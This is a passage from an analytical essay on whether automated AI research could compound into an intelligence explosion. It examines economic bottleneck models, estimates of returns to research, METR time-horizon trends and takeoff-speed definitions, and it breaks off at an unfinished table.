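Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of them go to something nobody can speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the total speed-up can never be more than tenfold. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic for computer programs, which can run no faster than their slowest part allows.

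Economists call such steps weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) applies the idea to research in general. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much a shortage of one kind of work holds up the rest. Economists measure the last of these with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. If σ is between zero and 1, extra work helps up to a limit, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

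If machines do half the tasks, σ is 0.5, and a dollar spent on machines initially buys as much work as a dollar spent on people, then by Jones's formula, making the machines ten times as good speeds up research by a factor of 2.3. Making them a hundred times as good raises that to 3.3, and infinitely good machines would raise it only to 4. The gains shrink because laboratories shift their budgets towards whatever is slowing them down. Machines take half of the spending at first but only 9 percent once they are a hundred times as good. In this model, the effect of a small improvement in machines is proportional to their share of the budget, so making them 1 percent better speeds up research by 0.5 percent at first but by only 0.09 percent at that later point.

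Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely good machines do nine tenths of the tasks and σ is still 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold rather than tenfold, because the laboratory can move people from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, where ten times as many people get the work done faster. The limit falls to tenfold as σ approaches zero.

### Removing the weak links

The obvious reply to Jones is that automation doesn't stop at nine tenths. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which emphasizes weak links, provides some of the best evidence both for and against this reply.

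They start with a thought experiment about the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. If AI did all the work software does now, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 2 percent when σ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value they prefer, the gain is smaller. Even infinite productivity in all the cognitive work that people do, which they put at a third of the economy, would add only 18 percent.

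In their history of automation, however, they estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Making machines better at tasks they already did contributed little. Most of the gain came from removing weak links by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

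Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation yields more ideas, which yield more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth is nearly 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060. The second result requires machines to take over every task eventually. If people must always do some small share of the work, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. For decades before that, growth looks much the same whether or not machines will eventually take over every task.

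In this model, a singularity therefore depends on automating the very last tasks, while rapid growth before then depends mostly on how soon the other tasks are automated. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can accelerate only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. His example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation sooner, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links.

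AI research may have fewer of these links than the whole economy does. It doesn't need kindergarten teachers or electricians, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, but it does need experiments.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI could soon supply almost unlimited research labour. The supply of chips on which to run experiments can't grow nearly as fast. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, cites reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 of $700 million spent on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. With those shares, the standard formula gives the largest speed-up that unlimited labour could bring if the company got no more chips:

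| Elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.7 | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | about 120 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

This table covers almost the whole dispute over a software-only explosion. It runs from values near the top, where automating every AI researcher would make little difference, to values near the bottom, where a shortage of chips would make little difference. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but that values below 1 are common elsewhere in the economy.

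Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper over that time relative to researchers' pay. Companies that respond to such a change by raising computing power per researcher more than in proportion are treating computing power and researchers as substitutes, while those that respond less than in proportion seem to need both.

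The two versions of the estimate give opposite results. One uses raw computing power, which has grown vastly per researcher, and labour and computing power look like substitutes. The other uses computing power relative to the size of the best models at the time. Those models have grown so much that a full-scale experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation costs less. On this measure, the two inputs look like complements, with σ below 1.

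The disagreement is about whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a trick that works on a small model usually works on a large one, clever researchers can learn a lot from small tests, and the first version is closer to the truth. If some effects appear only at full scale, clever researchers still need enough chips to run large experiments. Two of the four companies didn't exist before 2021, so the data cover fewer than 30 company-years, and neither result deserves much weight.

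There is also a good argument that the table is too pessimistic. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the chips it already has. Both inputs double, so neither becomes a bottleneck, whatever σ is. This works only if experiments stay the same size. If each discovery requires a test on a model as large as the latest one, companies will use the saved computing power for bigger models.

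Whitfill adds that σ might change as the industry grows. Labour could replace computing power well enough to start an explosion, then become a worse substitute until the explosion fizzled out. Later work hasn't resolved the matter. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* compares the usual formula with one modelled on Jones's growth equation, but nobody can yet measure its most important unknown, which has no historical precedent.

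### Too many researchers at once

Even with enough chips, a company might not be able to use all its new researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the standard models have overlooked this (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, July 2026).

He first contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many chairs, but two research teams given the same problem might write the same paper, and the second copy would add almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into separate useful pieces, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

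The Jones equation allows for some duplication of work through the exponent λ, but it sets no maximum on how much adding researchers can speed up research. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times as fast, finishing ten years of research in a day. Trammell finds that implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them run many tests at the same time, but somebody would have to build it first.

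Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets many researchers work productively at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Progress then depends on the number of researchers or the number the technology can usefully employ, whichever is smaller. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the limit in the past. Automation could add so many researchers that the technology becomes the limit instead.

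What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- **Full explosion.** The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, so it never matters, and the conventional models are right.
- **Slower explosion.** The ceiling rises more slowly than the supply of researchers, but still fast enough for growth to accelerate.
- **Faster but steady growth.** The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

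The Jones equation can show how much is at stake. This example assumes that λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that software efficiency at first doubles every year, and that the ceiling matters from the start. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the company may not have useful work for them all.

| Rise in usable researchers with each doubling of efficiency | Growth exponent (p) | Result |
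|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.5 | singularity after 2.9 years |
| 62 percent | 1.2 | singularity after 7.2 years |
| 41 percent | 1 | steady exponential growth |

Historical data on returns to research can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they come from a period when the ceiling was not yet limiting progress. The data can still count against an explosion. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model gives no explosion on a fixed stock of chips either. But faster improvement is no longer enough to establish that an explosion will happen.

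Trammell gives two reasons why AI research in particular has a ceiling. One is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for others, which sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and avoid all working on the same promising area.

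AI should be better than people at some aspects of working together, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work together, after which the limit would again rise only as fast as the technology improved. But copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

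AI can also speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. Each copy can become more intelligent, and AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a rival company. According to some growth models, keeping them would help a great deal. Trammell concludes that automation will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that whether and when it does depends partly on the ceiling.

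He also proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and find the size at which extra agents began to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Then they would repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether that size changed.

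A group that makes more progress also reaches harder problems sooner, so its advantage looks smaller than it is. The experiment could avoid this by comparing how long each group takes to reach the same modest target. It would be cheap by the standards of AI companies. Its second half, with the better tools, is more valuable because the three cases differ in how fast the ceiling rises, not in how high it is today.

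### Brakes inside the laboratories

Economic models treat research as a uniform input that companies can buy more of. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, describes research as less orderly in *State of play of AI progress*. He wrote the article in 2025 for his newsletter, Interconnects, to dispute forecasts that AI would soon make AI research 100 times as productive.

Lambert argues that for that to happen, the slow part of research would have to be writing code and using chips efficiently, where success is easy to score. Much of the work is instead looking through data, developing intuitions and launching large training runs on a hunch. When he and his colleagues trained a model called Tülu 3, they found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. They hadn't been aiming for that, and he doesn't think an AI optimising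 a narrow score would have looked for it. The systems that have most outclassed people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned in environments that contained only the game.

Lambert also expects companies to ration computing power. Research competes for chips with serving customers and with training the next model, where the gains are fairly predictable, so managers are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips to pursue their own ideas. He suggests watching how companies divide their chips among these uses, because if research progress compounded, they would put an ever larger share into research, and serving customers would become a lower priority.

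Lambert also asked why AI, with all of human knowledge at its disposal, had made no discoveries, but it has since produced the proofs of autumn 2026. Those proofs don't refute the rest of the case, because they are the kind of work a computer can check. Rationing may slow growth for longer, but a company that believed an explosion was near could choose not to ration.

### Physical and financial ceilings

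Thorstad's remaining objection is that growth runs into physical and financial limits. Packing more transistors onto a chip pushes more energy through it, and too much heat destroys the chip. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, small enough for quantum effects to start to interfere. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end this decade, if it hadn't ended already.

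So far, companies have got round these limits by buying more chips, so the world's stock of AI computing power has kept doubling every seven months even as transistors approached their minimum size. But buying more chips takes more electricity and money, which are also limited, since no company can spend more than the world produces.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn such limits into conditions on the growth equation. They start from quantities that data centre operators already record, including power, cooling and the speed at which data moves between chips and memory. Each limits how fast a system can improve. If that limit never rises, capability can grow at most linearly, however strong the feedback. They point out that a government or company could impose such a limit on purpose, for instance by capping a data centre's power.

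Physics sets one limit on computing that no invention can remove. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A data centre that draws one gigawatt therefore can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. But a current AI chip uses over a hundred million times that minimum for each arithmetic operation. Even allowing for the many bits that one operation erases, chips could improve enormously before this limit matters. Limits on heat, factories and power stations will matter much sooner, though money and engineering can ease them.

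### What the limits exclude

The physical ceilings are enough to exclude a lasting singularity, but they leave open how high the curve goes first.

Ruling out a large acceleration takes a much stronger argument. A sceptic would have to show that the unautomated part of AI research is big, that neither clever experiments nor extra labour can make up for it, and that AI won't take it over soon. With OpenAI's 2024 budget and a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.7 (see the table above), enough to fit 20 months of research into a year. With a σ of 0.9, it could fit centuries of research into a few years. Nobody has measured σ well enough to choose between these values.

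Thorstad distinguishes growth that has *accelerated*, by jumping to a higher rate, from growth that is *accelerating*, with a rate that keeps rising. He argues against the second, which leaves room for a large one-off jump. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It still defends as credible the narrower claim that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety, and little in the sceptics' case contradicts this claim.

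## What measurements of AI progress can show

The dispute over compounding depends on a few quantities that researchers can try to measure, but the existing data are consistent with every position. A singularity driven by software alone requires returns to research, r, above 1. If growth is already speeding up, doubling times should be getting shorter. If bottlenecks are as severe as some sceptics think, even AI that does much of a laboratory's coding should speed up its research only slightly.

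### Returns to research in chess, vision and language

To estimate r, researchers need records of the effort that went into a technology and how much it improved over the same years. If each doubling of total effort doubles efficiency, r is 1. Hardly any software has good records of both effort and improvement.

Stockfish, a free chess program, is an exception because its developers work in the open. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The developers had estimated the gain in Elo points from each improvement. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted these gains into the extra computing time needed to improve play equally, so a change that helped as much as doubling the computing time counted as a doubling of efficiency. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly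 below the threshold of 1, and if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above it.

They also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (which finds the best plan under given constraints) and SAT solvers (which look for a way to make a logical formula true). All four medians were above 1, but this is weaker evidence than the single chess figure. For each field they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published in it. One data point per field can't show whether the equation fits, and none of the four results was statistically significantly different from 1.

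Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The argument for a singularity depends on software that takes less computing power to *run*, because the same hardware could then run more AI researchers. The computer vision data measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs.

A well-known estimate of r for the whole American economy is about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. If r is 0.3, doubling the level of technology takes ten times the research effort. Software is evidently much easier to improve than most things, which is why the argument for a singularity is mainly about software.

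Estimates for language models are newer and less stable. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first measured research effort by the number of published papers and estimated r at 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. They then used OpenAI's research inputs from 2022 to 2025 instead. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and got an r of about 0.96.

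Counting effort differently thus halved the estimate, and both counts are incomplete. Counting only language papers leaves out work on computer vision, which contributed a lot to residual connections, a common design feature of language models. Counting only OpenAI's spending leaves out whatever its researchers learned from university research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would mean fewer doublings of effort for the same progress, and therefore a higher r.

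A shortage of chips could move the figure much further in the other direction. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, only the researchers' share of the effort, one third, compounds. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide every estimate by three, lowering 1.89 to 0.63 and the others to even less. Whether the cut is justified depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has settled.

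The newest estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the leading laboratories' staff, which has been about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Four published records of efficiency are available, and each would give a different r if used alone:

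| What the record measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training that don't depend on the model's size | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

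The first record measures the right thing, but it covers a small set of open models over a short period. The last comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. This suggests that much of what looks like software progress happened because companies were also building bigger models. Epoch AI had a similar worry about its own estimates, since hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds. An r measured while computing power was growing may be too high for a scenario in which computing power stays constant.

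Pooling the four records gives Tadepalli an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The table below sets it beside the other estimates. (The intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's figure are 95 percent intervals, and those from Ho and Whitfill are 90 percent.)

| Kind of research | Source | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | Epoch AI | 0.25 to 0.32 | – |
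| Chess software | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, counting papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, counting OpenAI's inputs | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | – |
| Language models, counting laboratory staff | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

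Only one of the intervals excludes 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't trust the count of papers behind it.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49 percent produced a software explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges reflect what people have published and the data come from a time when AI did little of the research. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is what to measure next. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than everything else in the model combined.

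### Is growth already faster than exponential?

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve to each system's results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

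A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean the system works for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours in one of METR's analyses. On tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times for three overlapping periods:

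| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter doubling times in later periods could reflect super-exponential growth, or a single change in 2023 or 2024 from one steady exponential to a steeper one. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, takes roughly the second view. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of what companies spend on computing, because that share can't keep growing afterwards.

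The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Both calculations used mostly the same models.

Equal steps in the horizon may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

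The best models crossed this easy stretch at about the time the trend steepened. By METR's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in early 2025. But the pace held up afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, which means the horizon doubled about every 113 days. The speed-up since the early years seems real, but it is much harder to tell whether the growth rate is still rising.

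A close exponential fit does little to rule out accelerating growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR's original exponential fit had an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. But if the growth rate had risen steadily to three times its initial value over the period, with models released at even intervals, a straight line through the logarithms of the measurements would still have an R² of 0.98.

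METR compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better. This is some evidence against a singular curve, but the comparison only covered models released up to March 2025, so it missed most of the fast period. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, explains why METR doesn't fit an S-curve. Growth shows no sign of slowing, and the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. A hyperbola has the same problem, because tiny differences in the data would give very different dates for the singularity.

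By 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from no better than Opus 4.5 to 12 times better. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

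*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, introduced a new collection of much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR found that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One would expect this if the research loop hadn't yet raised the growth rate much, or if it had but other things had got harder at the same time.

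Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including attempts in which they failed. Counting the failures lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimates that capping task length at eight hours reduces the horizon by 10 to 15 percent. An error that stretches every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if the professionals METR assigned to the hard tasks were better than those it assigned to the easy ones. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would have understated the growth.

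Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the available tasks, but even the low end of the full range, eight minutes, is ahead of the prediction. The jump could reflect accelerating growth, or a single improvement in how the model works, after which progress would return to its old pace from a higher level. Results from several more models will be needed to tell which.

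### How much faster AI makes AI research

Tadepalli also uses METR's data to estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks. If long tasks make up the same share of research as they do of METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That would be more than fast enough for an explosion. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much research.

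In METR's original work on time horizons, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In a follow-up, their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

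How companies train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A research loop that automated only the checkable work would be fast but would still need people, and its speed would depend on how long they took to do the rest.

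AI companies have better data on this than anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per researcher are also at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025.

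These numbers measure activity, and a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in progress. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labour as before. With the crowding exponent λ at 0.6, as in the earlier example with the Jones equation, research would then go about 2.3 times as fast. An agent's day is presumably worth less, because over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. The rise in experiments is also hard to attribute to AI, because OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, as the tasks hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' time.

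In November, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic that tried to measure progress directly. According to Newsroom America, the study suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. If that is right, it is evidence against the tightest computing bottlenecks. With OpenAI's 2024 budget and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and computing power, even unlimited labour could speed up research only 1.7-fold without more chips. A doubling would mean either that labour replaces computing power more easily than that or that better algorithms are getting more research out of the same chips. The evidence is thin because it covers only one company and outsiders can't check the redacted parts.

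A speed-up of two also doesn't show that progress is compounding faster than exponentially. That would require the speed-up to keep rising as AI improves. If AI efficiency rose tenfold over some period and its percentage growth rate doubled, the growth exponent p in the power-law equation would be about 1.3, which leads to a singularity. But this calculation is valid only if everything else stayed the same. The laboratories' staff and computing power have both been growing several-fold a year, and would have raised the growth rate even if AI had contributed nothing. To find p, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from that of staff and computing power at two or more levels of AI capability, and companies don't publish enough data to do this.

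### When a straight line is also an exponential

Even with better data, the shape of growth in AI capability would depend on the scale used to measure it, and nobody has agreed on a scale.

A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 percent a year. Ord finds the same ambiguity in general measures of AI, where researchers rarely discuss which scale is the natural one.

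Whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the units. If a quantity follows a double exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows in a straight line. Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity, however, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. Ord therefore argues that people looking for a singularity needn't choose between a measure and its logarithm.

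This no longer works when one of the scales has a ceiling, as the percentage of correct answers does. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when that percentage merely reaches 100. To see what can happen, assume that an AI agent fails at a constant rate as it works through a task, and that its developers reduce this rate by the same amount every year:

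| Years elapsed | Failures per 100 hours of human work | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 hours |
| 1 | 8 | 8.7 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 17 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The horizon follows an exact hyperbola to a singularity in year five, while the failure rate simply falls in a straight line to zero.

Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from how they measure something. The first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, had singularities at the event horizon and at the centre. A change of coordinates removes the one at the horizon, as physicists established decades later, but no such change removes the one at the centre.

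An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could do the kinds of task in METR's collection, at any length, without ever failing. But the system might still be unable to learn on the job, or need far more examples than a person does. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would speed up the research loop much, because the loop's speed depends on how quickly AI completes tasks, and the horizon measures only how long those tasks can be.

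Effective compute has a similar weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not help AI with problems whose answers nobody can score automatically. Recent progress has relied heavily on automatic scoring. A singularity in effective compute could therefore leave AI worse than people at the kinds of judgement METR tested.

### A measured stretch and the rest of the curve

Even on a suitable scale, the returns to research can change after the measurements stop. Suppose r is 1.2 today and stays there until software is a million times as efficient, then drops to 0.8 because the good ideas have run out. Every measurement before the drop would indicate a singularity, but it would not happen. Conversely, r could stay below 1 for years while people still did part of the work, then rise above 1 once AI took over the last part.

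Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out unless we already know the form of the equation. There is good reason to doubt that we do. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed the Jones equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range of data the equation has been fitted to.

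Measurement error matters more when estimates are close to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07. An explosion in that model also requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough, and when Tadepalli takes the weaker of the two returns in each simulation, the median is 0.99. Only the first number implies a singularity, but Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between the two because the data are so rough.

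The measurements still have some value. Ord counts returns (r) above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against one. Observers would have good reason to worry if they saw r stay above 1 through several doublings, with chips and staff held constant and each round of research getting shorter.

Experiments could supply some of this evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. This would show how much a shortage of chips slows research, which is otherwise hard to measure because staff, chips and algorithms all grow together. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But a test at the largest scale takes as much computing power as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could run it.

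## What each kind of growth means for the speed of takeoff

If those experiments showed that the growth exponent p was 1.05, we would know that the curve had a singularity, at least while the power law held. But we still wouldn't know whether AI would take a month or a generation to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, because that also depends on how fast growth starts and where it stops.

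### Slow and fast takeoff

Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Few people now expect the fast kind. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that experiments and training runs take time even when AI does the research. Most of the current dispute is therefore about takeoffs Bostrom would call moderate, such as the one in a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that reaches infinity within six years.

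The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more useful test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19 percent a year over those four years, roughly six times the recent rate. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived.

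A takeoff can be slow by this test and still end in a singularity. If world output followed a hyperbola with p equal to 2, it would double between eight and four years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling would begin only two years before it. Conversely, if output grew at 3 percent a year until cheap AI workers arrived and then doubled every year, the takeoff would be fast, but growth would only be exponential, so there would be no singularity.

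80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, describes two main camps. The "faster" camp expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms, while the "slower" camp expects an acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. 80,000 Hours thinks the algorithmic feedback loop would probably run out of improvements fairly quickly, but robots that build robots and invent better ones could keep accelerating until they reached physical limits. Growth might therefore stay super-exponential for longer in the slower takeoff.

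### How long a thousandfold gain takes

A fairer way to compare growth paths is to ask when each one reaches a given level. Ord's sum of waiting times gives the answer if we stop adding at that level instead of going on to infinity. For a hyperbola, the time to grow M-fold is

t = t*(1 − M^(−(p−1)))

where t* is the time to the singularity. In the table, every path starts with a doubling time of one year, except that AI speeds up the second one tenfold at the outset. For the double exponential, the percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 + log A, with A starting at 1.

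| Path | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | Billion-fold | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
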